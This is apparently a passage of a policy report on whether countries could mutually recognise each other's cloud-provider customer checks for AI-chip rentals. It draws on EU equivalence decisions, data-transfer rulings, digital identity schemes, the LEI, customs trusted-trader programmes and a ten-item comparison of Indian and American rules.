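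The European Commission compares results, so the foreign rules need not copy the EU's wording. For example, in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/215* (2025), it judged British clearing houses by whether they would expose European firms to more risk than EU clearing houses would. A clearing house stands between the two sides of a financial contract and pays one side if the other defaults.

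A cloud regulator could compare results too. Country B might require its resellers to interview a customer's directors by video, while country C requires certified copies of their passports. C could accept B's method if it exposed false identities about as often as C's own. But C would need figures on how well both methods worked, and these would be hard to get.

An equivalence decision can cover all or part of a country's rules, last indefinitely or expire, and carry conditions. The Commission must also make it compatible with EU foreign policy, including sanctions, so the process is not purely technical. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Commission sets out its equivalence policy with non-EU countries* (2019) reports that the Commission sees equivalence mainly as a way to manage risk. Another law firm, Debevoise & Plimpton (2017), expected the Commission to have more risks to address when companies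 would rely heavily on a decision about a country, as they probably would for Britain. It also noted that, in past decisions, the Commission had not consistently examined a country's supervision as closely as its rules.

After the European Commission rules a country's laws on clearing houses equivalent, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) must still recognise each clearing house individually, and it needs a cooperation arrangement with the foreign supervisor. Under the Commission's decision on Britain, ESMA must have immediate and continuing access to information on matters such as collateral and stress tests. The arrangement must also provide for emergencies and for prompt notice of changes to the clearing houses or the rules. The Commission monitors British rules and can amend, suspend or revoke its decision at any time.

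C could divide its decision in the same way, by first ruling on B's laws and supervision and then approving resellers one by one.

### The dispute over American clearing houses

The EU had to rule American regulation equivalent before ESMA could recognise American clearing houses. The two sides announced a solution in February 2016, after more than three years of talks.

American and European regulators disagreed mainly about margin, the collateral that a clearing house collects in case a trader defaults. For futures, American rules required enough margin to cover one day's price movement, calculated separately for each customer. European rules required enough for two days but let clearing houses offset customers' opposing positions against one another.

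Neither method was always stricter. Suppose one customer holds 100 contracts that gain if a price rises, and another holds 60 that gain if it falls. The price might move by $1,000 per contract in one day or $1,400 in two.

American method: (100 + 60) × $1,000 = $160,000

European method: (100 − 60) × $1,400 = $56,000

If both customers had bet on a rise, the American method would still collect $160,000, but the European method would collect $224,000.

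The CFTC's *The United States Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the European Commission* (2016) sets out the compromise between the CFTC, which regulates US derivatives, and the European Commission. The EU would accept American regulation for clearing houses that met extra conditions: using a two-day period for their members' own futures positions, limiting how sharply margin requirements rose in a crisis, and holding enough money to survive the default of two large members. American farm-commodity contracts traded and cleared in the US were exempt. The European Commission issued the ruling, *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2016/377* (2016), on 15 March. It opened the way for American clearing houses to keep serving European firms, and for European banks to avoid higher capital requirements when using them.

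Each side made its own decision, but the two were linked, since a unilateral decision can still require something in return. EU law on clearing houses requires the other country to have an "effective equivalent system" for recognising foreign ones, and the CFTC published a notice explaining how American law met this condition.

### Accepting some rules and not others

As its part of the agreement, the CFTC ruled on 16 March 2016 that European clearing houses registered with it could meet certain American requirements by complying with the corresponding EU ones, an arrangement called substituted compliance (*Statement of CFTC Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo*, 2016). The clearing houses remained registered in the United States and still had to follow the other American rules. According to the law firm Shearman & Sterling, CFTC staff also promised to simplify registration for European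 clearing houses.

The EU can also grant partial equivalence, but the American approach makes it especially easy to treat each rule separately. This could suit cloud checks. If B's resellers identified only individual owners, C might accept B's rules on verifying a company's registration and directors but still require its own check on the chain of parent companies. The resellers would save less work than under full equivalence, and they would have to keep track of which of C's rules still applied.

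### Swiss stock exchanges

From January 2018, if a share was regularly traded in the EU, EU investment firms generally had to trade it on an EU exchange or on a foreign one that the European Commission had ruled equivalent. The rule covered the shares of many large Swiss companies.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2017/2441* (2017) found that Swiss exchanges passed all four tests because Switzerland supervised them effectively and had adequate rules on admitting shares to trading, informing investors and preventing market abuse. But the Commission limited the decision to one year and tied its renewal to progress on a broader treaty with Switzerland, the same treaty that later held up recognition of Swiss medical devices. According to *Last-Minute Christmas Gift With a Catch*, by the Swiss foreign-policy think tank foraus, a draft leaked in November 2017 had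 neither a time limit nor a link to the treaty. The final version was the first equivalence decision to refer explicitly to political issues.

By December 2018 negotiators had agreed on a draft treaty, and the Swiss government was about to consult the public on it. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2018/2047* (2018) extended equivalence for six months. The Commission again found that the exchanges met all the tests, and again cited the state of the treaty as a reason for the time limit. In June 2019 the Swiss government asked for clarifications on state subsidies, wage protection and free movement. The Commission was willing to clarify the text but not to renegotiate it, and let equivalence expire on 30 June.

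Bruegel's *The consequences of Switzerland's lost equivalence status* (2019) explains how Switzerland avoided most of the damage. The Swiss government stopped EU exchanges from trading the shares of companies listed in Switzerland. Once these shares were no longer traded in the EU, the EU's rule no longer applied to them, and European firms could buy them in Zurich without equivalence.

EU trading venues had handled about 30 percent of Swiss share turnover, according to Global Trading's *Minimal Disruption In Swiss Equity Trading Volumes, So Far* (2019), and more than 300 Swiss shares disappeared from them on 1 July. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, found little effect on prices or volumes in the first weeks. The president of SIX, which runs the main Swiss exchange, later said its share of trading in Swiss companies had risen from 70 percent to nearly 100 percent, according to Swissinfo's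 *Swiss stock exchange benefited from EU ban, says SIX president*. SIX had an interest in presenting this as a success.

Investors and companies were still worse off in some ways. According to a study of $36 billion of trades, reported in Private Banker International, trading shares in small and medium-sized companies had become a fifth more expensive. The law firm Loyens & Loeff points out that Swiss companies could no longer list their shares in both Switzerland and the EU, and that cross-border mergers became harder.

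Switzerland lifted its countermeasure for the EU on 1 May 2025, after the EU narrowed its trading rule. Switzerland was still seeking equivalence, according to the State Secretariat for International Finance's *Measure to protect Swiss stock exchange infrastructure* (2025). Britain, no longer bound by EU law, had recognised Swiss exchanges in February 2021.

The Swiss countermeasure worked because of how the EU had written its rule. A country whose cloud customer checks lost recognition might not have a similar remedy. If C stopped accepting B's files, B could retaliate against C's companies, but it could not make the files valid in C.

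### British clearing houses

Britain's clearing houses became foreign to the EU when Britain left the single market at the end of 2020, and European firms could not easily replace them. One British clearing house still handles more than 90 percent of centrally cleared euro interest-rate contracts, excluding those traded on exchanges.

The Commission has ruled British regulation equivalent three times, for a limited period each time.

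| Decision adopted | Expiry date |
|---|---|
| 21 September 2020 | 30 June 2022 |
| 8 February 2022 | 30 June 2025 |
| 30 January 2025 | 30 June 2028 |

Britain had copied the relevant EU rules into its own law, and the Bank of England continued to supervise the clearing houses. The Commission had some doubts about Britain's temporary system for recognising foreign clearing houses, because the Bank had wide powers to withdraw recognition. The Commission still accepted that Britain met the condition "at this point in time".

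The time limits had more to do with the EU's dependence on Britain. In the 2025 decision, the Commission said it wanted European firms to rely less on foreign clearing houses, and that three years would give new EU rules time to work. These rules require some firms to keep active accounts at EU clearing houses and clear part of their business there. ESMA was due to assess the results by 25 June 2026, and the Commission must report within six months of that deadline.

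British clearing houses have kept their access so far. According to FX News Group's *ESMA extends tiering and recognition of three UK-based CCPs*, ESMA extended its recognition of three to match the new expiry date.

The reasons for these limits are partly technical and partly political. In a crisis, European authorities could have trouble protecting their banks if most of the contracts were at a clearing house they did not control. But the EU also wants to attract clearing business from London. The argument with the United States over margin was mostly technical, although both sides' clearing houses had money at stake. The refusal to renew Swiss equivalence was political, since the Commission had found no fault in how Switzerland regulated its exchanges.

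The British and Swiss cases also suggest that a country is less likely to lose equivalence when its partner depends on it. Ending British equivalence abruptly could have destabilised EU markets, so the Commission renewed it even though relations after Brexit were often poor. If many of C's data centres depended on customers from B's resellers, C would have a similar reason to renew B's equivalence.

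### A treaty between Britain and Switzerland

Britain and Switzerland have chosen a more reciprocal arrangement. Under the Berne Financial Services Agreement, each country recognises the other's regulation and supervision in parts of insurance, asset management, wealth management, securities services and financial market infrastructure. They signed the treaty in December 2023, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to PwC's *New opportunities for Swiss financial institutions in the UK* (2026).

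The Berne Financial Services Agreement between Britain and Switzerland covers wholesale and sophisticated clients, according to *Berne Financial Services Agreement for UK and Swiss firms* from the FCA, a British financial regulator. A firm needs authorisation at home for the service it wants to offer and a place on the relevant register. CMS's *UK Implementation of the Berne Financial Services Agreement* explains that eligible Swiss investment firms can serve professional and wealthy clients in Britain without British authorisation, although British regulators keep some supervisory and enforcement powers. The two countries' supervisors have also signed a memorandum on cooperation.

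The restriction to sophisticated clients limits the harm if one country's supervision fails, because these clients should be better able to protect themselves. A cloud agreement would have no direct equivalent of this safeguard, because a bad customer check would mostly put members of the public at risk, rather than the customer or the provider.

The agreement is a treaty, so both governments have a say in its terms, whereas Switzerland had no vote on whether the EU renewed equivalence for Swiss exchanges. The agreement has been in force for less than a year, so it is too early to tell how well it would survive a serious dispute.

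### Why the EU's top court struck down two data arrangements

The EU restricts transfers of personal data to countries that the European Commission has not found to protect it adequately. To be found adequate, a country must provide protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, but its laws do not have to be identical.

The first arrangement with the United States, Safe Harbor, began in 2000 and was open to American companies that promised to follow a set of privacy principles. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, complained that Facebook was sending his data to the United States, where intelligence agencies could obtain it. In 2015 the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down the Commission's decision approving Safe Harbor. The court objected that American authorities could get general access to people's communications, and that Europeans had no effective way to challenge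 this in court. It also found that the Commission had never properly established that American law provided enough protection.

In 2016 the Commission approved a replacement, Privacy Shield, which included an ombudsperson in the US State Department to handle complaints about surveillance. The court struck down Privacy Shield too in 2020, in another case that began with Schrems. It found that American surveillance programmes still went beyond what was strictly necessary, and that the ombudsperson was not independent enough and could not give the intelligence agencies binding orders. WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025) likewise attributes both rulings to American surveillance practices that fell short of EU standards on privacy and redress.

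The thousands of companies in these schemes lost access to them because of the American government's powers, whether or not they had kept their own promises. Many could still transfer data under standard contracts approved by the Commission, but they had to do more work to justify it. If a court in C struck down recognition of B's cloud checks, C's providers would have the simpler option of checking the customers themselves.

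### The present data framework

The third arrangement, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, dates from July 2023. Before then, President Biden had ordered new limits on surveillance and created the Data Protection Review Court to hear complaints from Europeans. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the framework. He also sits on the board of the French data protection authority but brought the case in a personal capacity (Allioui, 2025, *The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework*).

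The General Court dismissed the case on 3 September 2025. It held that the rules for appointing and dismissing the American court's judges did not undermine their independence. It also held that intelligence agencies did not need prior approval to collect data in bulk, as long as a court could review the collection afterwards. Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice on 31 October. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025) lists four grounds of appeal, which challenge both findings, the legal basis of the American court, and the president's power to secretly expand the permitted purposes of bulk collection.

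The appeal was still pending in November 2026, according to *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026). The framework therefore remains in force, with more than 3,700 participating organisations.

The Federal Trade Commission enforces the promises that American companies make under the framework, and the EU's decision cites the agency's independence. In 2026 the US Supreme Court upheld President Trump's removal of one of its commissioners without cause. The EU's data protection authorities asked the European Commission in July to review the framework. Officials on both sides told a conference in November that the ruling had not weakened the agency's ability to enforce companies' promises. Schrems was preparing a new challenge, and his organisation, noyb, argues in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* that the ruling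 has major implications for transfers.

The accepting country, C, would face the same problem if B's government gained the power to dismiss the head of its cloud regulator at will. The rules on customer checks would stay the same, but C might have less reason to trust the regulator to enforce them against a politically favoured company.

### The case for and against unilateral decisions

A government can act quickly on its own because it does not have to negotiate and ratify a treaty. The Commission adopted its second Swiss decision on 20 December 2018, and the decision applied 12 days later. The British-Swiss treaty took two years just to go from signature to entry into force. But speed depends on the two sides already agreeing on the substance, as the long dispute over American clearing houses shows.

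Control is probably a stronger argument for a unilateral decision. C's government would answer to its own public if a dangerous customer slipped through, so it has good reason to keep the final decision. After C recognises B's law, B could weaken it or stop funding its inspectors, and C would not want to wait for B's agreement before responding. A unilateral decision leaves C free to withdraw recognition.

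Companies in B would bear much of the resulting uncertainty. Suppose a reseller could spend $2 million on a system that met C's conditions and saved $500,000 a year on repeated checks. If recognition expired after three years, the reseller would have saved only $1.5 million and would lose money unless C renewed it. The reseller might reasonably decide not to build the system, even if C intended to renew.

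B's government would also worry that recognition could be used as leverage in unrelated disputes. It would think that a country that has met all the technical conditions should not lose recognition for this reason. Foraus called the EU's treatment of Swiss exchanges obvious discrimination. The Commission argued that it could not keep extending Switzerland's access to the single market without common rules for how their many agreements would work. This is a serious argument about the relationship as a whole, but refusing to recognise exchanges that had passed every test did not make European investors safer.

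Countries exposed to this kind of pressure may still want to keep the same freedom. When Britain and the EU negotiated their relationship after Brexit, both committed to respecting each other's ability to make equivalence decisions "in their own interest", according to ECMI (2020), a research institute on capital markets. B might likewise object to C's power to withdraw recognition at will, yet want to keep the power to stop recognising C's checks.

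## Could a verified identity or trusted-company status cross borders instead?

A company could use a digital credential to prove some facts about itself to a foreign compute provider, without either government having to assess the other's whole system of customer checks. Existing credentials can show that a company is registered and that a particular person may act for it, but usually not who ultimately controls the company or what it wants AI chips for. They would therefore replace only part of a customer check. Customs authorities also recognise each other's trusted traders, but they still inspect those companies, though less often.

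Governments and financial regulators built these systems for public services, trade and financial reporting, so they too are only an analogy for cloud checks.

A digital credential is a statement signed with its issuer's secret cryptographic key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature to confirm that the issuer made the statement and that nobody has altered it since. Checking the signature does not show whether the statement is true. If the issuer copied a false name from a company register, the credential would still pass this check.

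### How EU countries accept each other's electronic identities

According to Cyberwatching.eu, EU countries have had to accept certain electronic identities from other EU countries since 29 September 2018. For example, an Estonian can log in to a Spanish public service with an Estonian identity card.

Under EU law, a government that wants this treatment for its national scheme must give the other member states a description of the scheme to review at least six months before it formally notifies the European Commission. In the notification, it names the issuers and explains who supervises them, who is liable for mistakes and how it would suspend the scheme. The Commission publishes the scheme in an official list, and the other countries then have 12 months to start accepting it.

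Each scheme has one or more of three assurance levels, "low", "substantial" and "high". They reflect how carefully the issuer checks a person's identity and how hard it is for someone else to misuse the credential. A public body that requires "substantial" or "high" must accept a foreign credential at that level or above. So a Spanish office that requires "substantial" must accept a "high" credential from Estonia, but one that requires "high" can turn away a "substantial" credential from Romania. Accepting "low" credentials is optional.

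The Official Journal of the European Union's *Electronic identification schemes notified pursuant to Article 9(1)* (2024) lists schemes from 23 of the 27 EU countries, plus Norway and Liechtenstein, as of December 2024. Most are identity cards or phone apps for individuals. Only one, the Dutch eHerkenning, is marked as being for businesses.

The duty to accept these schemes covers online public services. A private company such as a compute provider may use them too, but the country that runs the scheme can set the terms.

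### A review that is not an audit

The other member states review a scheme before it goes on the list. Participation is voluntary under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1568* (2025). Participants normally divide into three working groups, which look at how people enrol, how the credential and the login work, and how the scheme is managed. The review lasts up to three months, or five if all participants agree.

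The reviewers work mainly from documents and technical seminars. They can ask for more information, but the government under review may refuse for reasons such as national security or business secrecy. If it refuses, it must provide a summary or redacted version. The final report lists what the reviewers asked for and did not get, but not the government's reasons.

The European Commission says these reviews "should not be understood as audits". Reviewers learn how a scheme is supposed to work, but not necessarily how often its issuers give a credential to the wrong person. For the same reason, written law was a poor guide to how incorporation firms behaved.

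If a scheme changes after its review in a way that is likely to affect security or trustworthiness, the government must report the change, and any member state can then ask for a new review of the parts that changed. Otherwise nobody can review the scheme again for two years. EU law also provides for independent bodies to certify a scheme's cybersecurity for up to five years, with a vulnerability assessment every two years. Parts certified this way do not need peer review.

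### Security breaches and liability

If a breach makes a scheme unreliable for use abroad, the government responsible must suspend or revoke the affected part without delay and tell the other countries. If it doesn't fix the problem within three months, it must withdraw the scheme, and the Commission takes the scheme off the list.

Estonia had a problem of this kind in 2017, before recognition became compulsory. Researchers found a flaw in the chips on its identity cards, and in November the government suspended the certificates of about 760,000 cards until their holders updated them. A technical flaw can affect every credential in a country at once, whereas a careless reseller endangers only its own customers' files. Compute providers that accepted credentials would therefore need another way to check customers while a scheme was suspended.

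Responsibility for mistakes also works differently than in banking, where the bank that relies on a check is normally responsible for it. Under EU law, an issuer that intentionally or negligently gives a credential to the wrong person is liable for the damage this causes in a cross-border transaction. The government and the operator of the login system are liable for failures in their own parts of the process. In the cloud example, this would let a provider in country C claim compensation from a careless issuer.

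### Digital wallets for people and companies

The EU is adding a digital identity wallet, a phone app for storing identity data and documents such as driving licences. Each member country must provide at least one by 24 December 2026, but Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reports that only three of the 27 had done so by mid-September. In early December, a senior Latvian official said that practically no country would meet the deadline and expected the wallet in the first half of 2027, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026). The Commission was still working on the certification requirements.

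Getting the wallets to work together has also been difficult. Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets* reports that 74 percent of 570 tests between different countries' systems succeeded, but only 44 percent of 101 tests against the EU's own reference software did. Fewer than a quarter of member states took part with a wallet app.

Wallets matter more to compute providers than the older schemes do, because some private companies will have to accept them. From about December 2027, medium-sized and large companies in sectors including digital infrastructure must accept a wallet if the customer asks, where a law or contract requires them to use strong authentication. Strong authentication means confirming a user with at least two independent factors, such as a phone and a fingerprint. A wallet would help a provider know who was logging in,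 but not who owned the customer.

The wallet rules reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *eIDAS-Regulation and Digital Omnibus* (2025) also prevent the issuer of a document from tracking where the holder uses it, unless the holder agrees. This would suit AI companies that do not want a foreign government to know which data centres they use. But it also means that an issuer could not warn anyone that a company was renting chips from several providers at once.

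Companies may eventually get their own wallet. The Commission proposed European Business Wallets in November 2025, and public bodies would have to accept them for certain purposes within 24 months of the law entering into force (Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes feedback period on Regulation*). Member governments agreed their position in June 2026. EU leaders wanted a final deal by the end of the year (The Brussels Times' *EU pushes for digital wallets to streamline cross-border business verification*), but talks could not begin until the European Parliament had adopted its own position. No deal was publicly known as of early December.

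A company could use the wallet to give employees different roles and to exchange official documents. But the governments' text in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation on the establishment of European Business Wallets* (2026) treats these roles as technical permissions that give no legal power to represent the company. An employee might be able to send an order for 2,000 chips from the company's wallet without authority to sign the contract, so the provider would still need to see a power of attorney or an entry in a company register.

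### Credentials from outside the EU

The EU's duty to accept foreign identities does not extend to the rest of the world. After Brexit, Britain deleted the chapter on electronic identification from its own version of *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014* (2014) on 31 December 2020.

The EU can recognise foreign "trust services", which include electronic signatures and signed statements about a company. It can do this through a mutual agreement or through a decision of its own, much like an equivalence decision. Either way, the foreign services must meet the requirements for the EU's highest category of provider, and the other country must publish a list of qualifying providers.

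To make recognition easier worldwide, UNCITRAL, the UN commission on trade law, wrote the *Model Law on the Use and Cross-border Recognition of Identity Management* as a template that countries can adopt or adapt. The UN General Assembly passed it without a vote on 7 December 2022. Its basic idea is that a foreign electronic identification should have the same legal effect as a domestic one if the method behind it is comparably reliable.

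A model law does not bind anyone until a country enacts it, and countries may disagree about what counts as comparably reliable. In comments on UNCITRAL's draft, BAFT, an association of banks in trade finance, pointed out that the draft called for assurance levels without explaining how to develop them. Countries A and C could therefore both adopt the model law and still disagree about whether a video interview was good enough to identify a company director. C would also have to state in its cloud rules that providers could use such a credential for customer checks.

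### The Legal Entity Identifier

The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a 20-character code for a company or other organisation, is already international. Financial regulators introduced it after the 2008 crisis so they could tell which companies were trading with one another. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) oversees the system and accredits the organisations that issue the codes. An issuer checks the company's name, address and registration number, usually against a public register, and GLEIF publishes the record free of charge.

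The record can also name the customer's direct and ultimate parents. The ultimate parent is the highest company whose consolidated accounts include the customer. A provider following the American remote-access rule could find this more useful than a list of beneficial owners, but the ultimate parent under accounting rules may not always be the same company as under American export law.

Ownership data are often missing. A company can report that it has no such parent, for example because individuals own it, or give a legal or other accepted reason for not naming one. A provider usually cannot check that explanation from the record alone.

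Records also go out of date. Companies are supposed to renew their LEIs every year, when the issuer rechecks the data, but many do not, and GLEIF then marks the code as lapsed. A lapsed code does not mean the company has closed, and even a current record may be nearly a year old. The provider should therefore check the renewal date and the reason for any missing parent company.

Anyone can copy an LEI from the public database, so quoting one proves nothing about who is quoting it. GLEIF has therefore created a digitally signed version, the verifiable LEI (vLEI). GLEIF's *vLEI Ecosystem Governance Framework* (2026) describes a chain of trust in which GLEIF approves issuers, which give credentials to companies and to the people who represent them. Their roles may be official, such as chief executive, or practical, such as purchasing manager. GLEIF's *Legal Entity vLEI Credential Framework*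 (2026) requires issuers to verify the identities of the company and its authorised representatives, who control the company's credential as a group.

The same issuers can revoke the credentials, for instance when a manager leaves. If an issuer has to be replaced, its customers get a grace period to find another, according to GLEIF's *Qualified vLEI Issuer Identifier Governance Framework and vLEI Credential Framework* (2026).

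Under GLEIF's *Legal Entity Official Organizational Role vLEI Credential Framework* (2025), when a company revokes an official's credential, the details disappear from the company's public LEI page instead of being marked as revoked. An investigator who looked at the page a year after the rental might find no sign that the person had ever held the role, so the provider would need to keep its own dated record of what it had checked.

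Marin and Castellani (2025), in *Organizational Identity for Cross-border Digital Trade*, propose using the vLEI under the UN model law. Marin works for GLEIF and Castellani for UNCITRAL's secretariat. The model law could give a foreign credential legal effect, while the vLEI provides a common technical format. But far fewer companies have a vLEI than an LEI.

### How customs authorities recognise trusted traders

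Governments can also vet a company in depth and let it use the result abroad. The EU's Authorised Economic Operator programme and America's Customs-Trade Partnership Against Terrorism (C-TPAT) give benefits to importers, exporters and transport companies that protect goods against tampering and smuggling. Officials examine a company's application and security procedures, and visit its sites.

The EU and the United States began working on mutual recognition in 2007. They compared their programmes in detail, ran a pilot project with American observers, and then visited companies together. Keus (2010), in *Conformity Assessment Systems*, describes a plan under which, after a first round, the United States could ask for up to 27 more joint visits in the EU, and the EU for up to five in the United States. The United States probably got more visits because the EU then had 27 member states, each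 with its own customs authority.

Recognition followed in May 2012. The decision, published in the Official Journal of the European Union, covers only the second and third tiers of C-TPAT, so it excludes companies that American officials have accepted but not yet validated. It also applies only to the programmes as they stood at the time. If either side changes its programme, the authorities may have to make more joint visits.

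The European Commission's *EU AEO and Mutual Recognition Agreements* lists fewer security checks and priority treatment among the benefits of mutual recognition. Customs authorities also take a company's trusted status into account when they vet its business partners. According to Spain's Agencia Tributaria, the parties to these agreements are working on a way to move trusted companies' priority shipments first after a border closure or other emergency.

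To get these benefits, a European exporter must give its customs number to its business partner in the other country, who enters it in the import declaration, according to the European Commission's *Mutual recognition*. American companies must agree to let the United States share their information with the EU. Officials can still open any container, and the company must still pay duties and obtain any licences the goods require.

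Because the benefits are limited, governments can offer them to countries they do not fully trust. The EU has had a similar arrangement with China since 2014.

A government could set up a comparable programme for cloud customers. Officials in country A might visit an AI company, trace its owners and parent companies, and check how it controls access to its accounts. If the company passed, country C could let it rent large numbers of chips with less delay. The visits would be worthwhile for a company that trains models all year, but not for a start-up that needs 2,000 chips once.

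Cloud providers also generally cannot look at their customers' code or data, whereas customs officers can open a trusted company's container if they become suspicious. C might have to make up for this missing safeguard by vetting trusted cloud customers more strictly at the start.

### Renting 2,000 chips with a company credential

Suppose the company from A has a vLEI, and its purchasing manager has a credential for that role. The manager signs the order for 2,000 chips, and the reseller in country B forwards it to the provider in C. The provider confirms that GLEIF approved the issuer, that the signatures are valid and that nobody has revoked the credentials.

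The provider can do all this without trusting the reseller, which is better than accepting the reseller's file. Unlike the American banks that relied on Danske's answers, the provider has a source that the reseller does not control.

| What the provider needs to know | What it learns | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Does the company exist? | Its registered name and LEI | Whether the register is accurate and the company does any real business |
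| May the manager act for it? | The manager's role | Whether the role includes signing a contract of this size |
| Who controls it? | Possibly its parent, from the LEI record | Individual owners and undisclosed parents |
| Why does it want the chips? | Nothing | Whether the company's own explanation is true |
| Who will use them? | Nothing | Whether the company will resell or lend its access |

A country could fill some of these gaps by requiring issuers to verify beneficial owners and add them to the credential. But the issuer would then be doing most of a customer check, and C would need to know who supervised the issuer and how well.

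Lending credentials is harder to prevent. A genuine company in country A, with no foreign parent, could rent the chips and give its passwords to a Chinese developer for a fee. Every credential would be valid, so checking them again would not reveal the arrangement. The provider would have to look for other signs, such as logins from unexpected places or an order far too large for the company's business.

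With a stolen credential, the company is a victim and has a reason to report the theft, so revocation can help if the provider notices it. Suppose a thief uses the manager's credential to start the 30-day rental, and the company discovers this and has the credential revoked at the end of the third day. A provider that checked only at sign-up would let the thief use the chips for the other 27 days:

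2,000 chips × 24 hours × 27 days = 1,296,000 chip-hours

That is 90 percent of the rental. A provider that checked every day would lose one more day at most. A credential may be revoked only because the manager changed jobs, so the provider should not cut off every customer whose credential is revoked. It could suspend the order until another representative confirmed it. It could also require two representatives to sign large orders, so that a thief would need both their keys.

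A common identifier would also help providers notice a customer that splits its order. The same LEI would appear in every reseller's file, and resellers could match it more reliably than a name with several spellings. A customer could still order through several subsidiaries, each with its own LEI. Providers would then find the connection only if the records listed the same parent.

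## What would two countries' cloud checks need to have in common?

Two countries' checks need to establish the same facts about the same customers, although each country can use its own methods to do so. The American and Indian rules don't meet this requirement, mainly because they serve different purposes. The American rule depends on where a customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters, which the Indian rules do not clearly require providers to record. A country could accept the facts from another country's check and still decide for itself which customers to admit, but only if the check had collected the facts needed for that decision.

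No government is known to have published an equivalence test for cloud checks. The ten-item test below borrows the European Commission's approach to financial rules, which compares what foreign rules achieve instead of how they are worded. As before, country B checks the customer and country C accepts the check.

### Where the rules must match

**Customers and computing power.** B's rules must cover every customer that C's rules cover. They can also cover more, so a country that checks everyone can satisfy one that checks only large customers. Gaps can appear if the two countries measure size differently. Suppose B checks customers whose rentals allow more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations in total, while C uses the American threshold of 12 million TPP. A customer that rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days has about 15.8 million TPP, which is above C's threshold. But those chips could perform only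 about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in that time, half of B's threshold. B's reseller would not have to check this customer, so it might have no file to send.

**Depth of ownership tracing.** B and C need the same definition of a parent company, and B's resellers must trace ownership as far up as C's would. Suppose a Singapore company belongs to a company in the British Virgin Islands, which belongs to one in Luxembourg, which belongs to one in Shenzhen. A reseller required to look only two levels up would stop at Luxembourg. Its file would be accurate, but a data centre applying the American rule would not know about the Shenzhen company.

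Ownership on paper can also differ from control. Kenyon (2026), in *For Compliance Teams*, cites a CBS News report that Nvidia sold advanced chips to companies that were ostensibly American-owned but controlled by Chinese entities. If B recorded only shareholdings, while C also counted control through loans or contracts, they would disagree about such companies.

**Resellers.** Both countries must require that the company using the chips be identified, however many resellers stand between it and the data centre. If the chips pass through three resellers and country B exempts the smallest, that company may go unidentified.

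**Intended use.** The two countries' questions must match, because a reseller will usually record only what its own country's rules require. For example, the American rule exempts commercial recommender systems. If a reseller recorded the purpose only as "machine learning", a data centre operator could not tell from the file whether the exemption applied.

**Reporting.** B's resellers can report to B's regulator in B's format, but the same events must trigger a report in both countries. If C needs to know when a customer gets a new parent company, B must require its resellers to report that change, and B's regulator must pass the report to C.

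### Where equal results are enough

The two countries could accept different evidence of identity, such as a certified passport, a video interview or a digital credential, if these methods exposed false identities about equally often.

**Rechecking.** If a reseller rechecks ownership once a year, a change will go unnoticed for six months on average. Quarterly checks reduce this to about six weeks. A reseller that gets automatic alerts from a company register might learn of changes sooner, even without scheduled checks.

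**Records.** B must require resellers to keep records for at least as long as C requires, and C must be able to get copies. Longer storage doesn't harm C, though it may conflict with privacy law.

**Supervision and penalties.** C can consider these two together, because a small risk of a large fine may deter bad checks as well as a large risk of a small one. Suppose B catches one careless reseller in ten each year and fines it $1 million, while C catches one in 50 and fines it $5 million. The expected penalty is the same:

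1/10 × $1,000,000 = 1/50 × $5,000,000 = $100,000

This works only if resellers can pay. A small reseller with $500,000 in assets can lose no more than that, so its expected loss would be $50,000 in B but $10,000 in C. Frequent inspections are probably worth more than large fines for small companies.

### Testing India's rules against the American one

India's 2022 directions and the American remote-access rule are useful to compare because both are in force. The table covers whether a check under the Indian directions could satisfy the American rule.

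| Item | What B and C must share | Would an Indian check be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Customers and computing power | B covers everyone C covers | Yes, India sets no minimum size |
| Evidence of identity | Equally reliable results | Probably, since providers must validate names and addresses |
| Ownership | The same definitions and depth | No, an "ownership pattern" may stop short of the ultimate parent |
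| Resellers | A duty to identify the company using the chips | Doubtful, as the directions do not clearly require providers to look beyond the direct customer |
| Intended use | The same questions | Partly, because the stated purpose may be too vague |
| Rechecking | Equally current information | Doubtful, as there is no fixed schedule |
| Records | At least the same storage period | Probably, since providers keep them for five years after a customer leaves |
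| Reporting | The same triggering events | No, providers must report cyber incidents but not new parent companies |
| Supervision | An equal chance of catching bad checks | Unknown, as there is little public evidence on inspections of customer files |
| Penalties | Equal deterrence | Doubtful, as India's maximum prison term is much shorter |

India's Information Technology Act allows up to a year in prison for failing to comply with CERT-In's directions, while wilful violations of US export law can lead to up to 20 years in prison. The difference in penalties may matter less than it seems, since a provider that expects no inspection may ignore either one.

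An American check would not satisfy India either, because a data centre that followed only the remote-access rule would not have to validate the address and telephone number of a customer renting one small server.

India's rules are closer to the American proposal of 2024, but a provider that meets one country's rules may still not meet the other's. Storing records for five years, as India requires, would satisfy the proposal's two-year minimum, but an American provider that deleted its records after two years would not meet India's requirement.

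For recognition to be mutual, the checks would have to meet the stricter country's standard on each item. An agreement between India and the United States would therefore require more customer information than either country does now. The checks would have to cover the customer's contact details and purpose for hiring the service, as India requires, and its chain of parent companies, as the American rule requires.

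### A check made for a different purpose

Differences in purpose are the hardest to resolve, because an accurate check can still be useless to the accepting country. An official investigating a cyberattack wants to know who rented a server and how to reach them, but usually doesn't need to know whether that person's employer is owned by a company in Shanghai or Seattle.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, by contrast, wants to stop certain countries' companies from using American chips to train models that could support military and intelligence work, such as weapons development and cyber-espionage.

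Suppose a Chinese company's subsidiary in country A has real directors, audited accounts and a good credit record. It would pass even a perfect fraud check, because it is not committing fraud, but a data centre may need an American licence to serve it. Making B's fraud check more accurate would therefore not help C.

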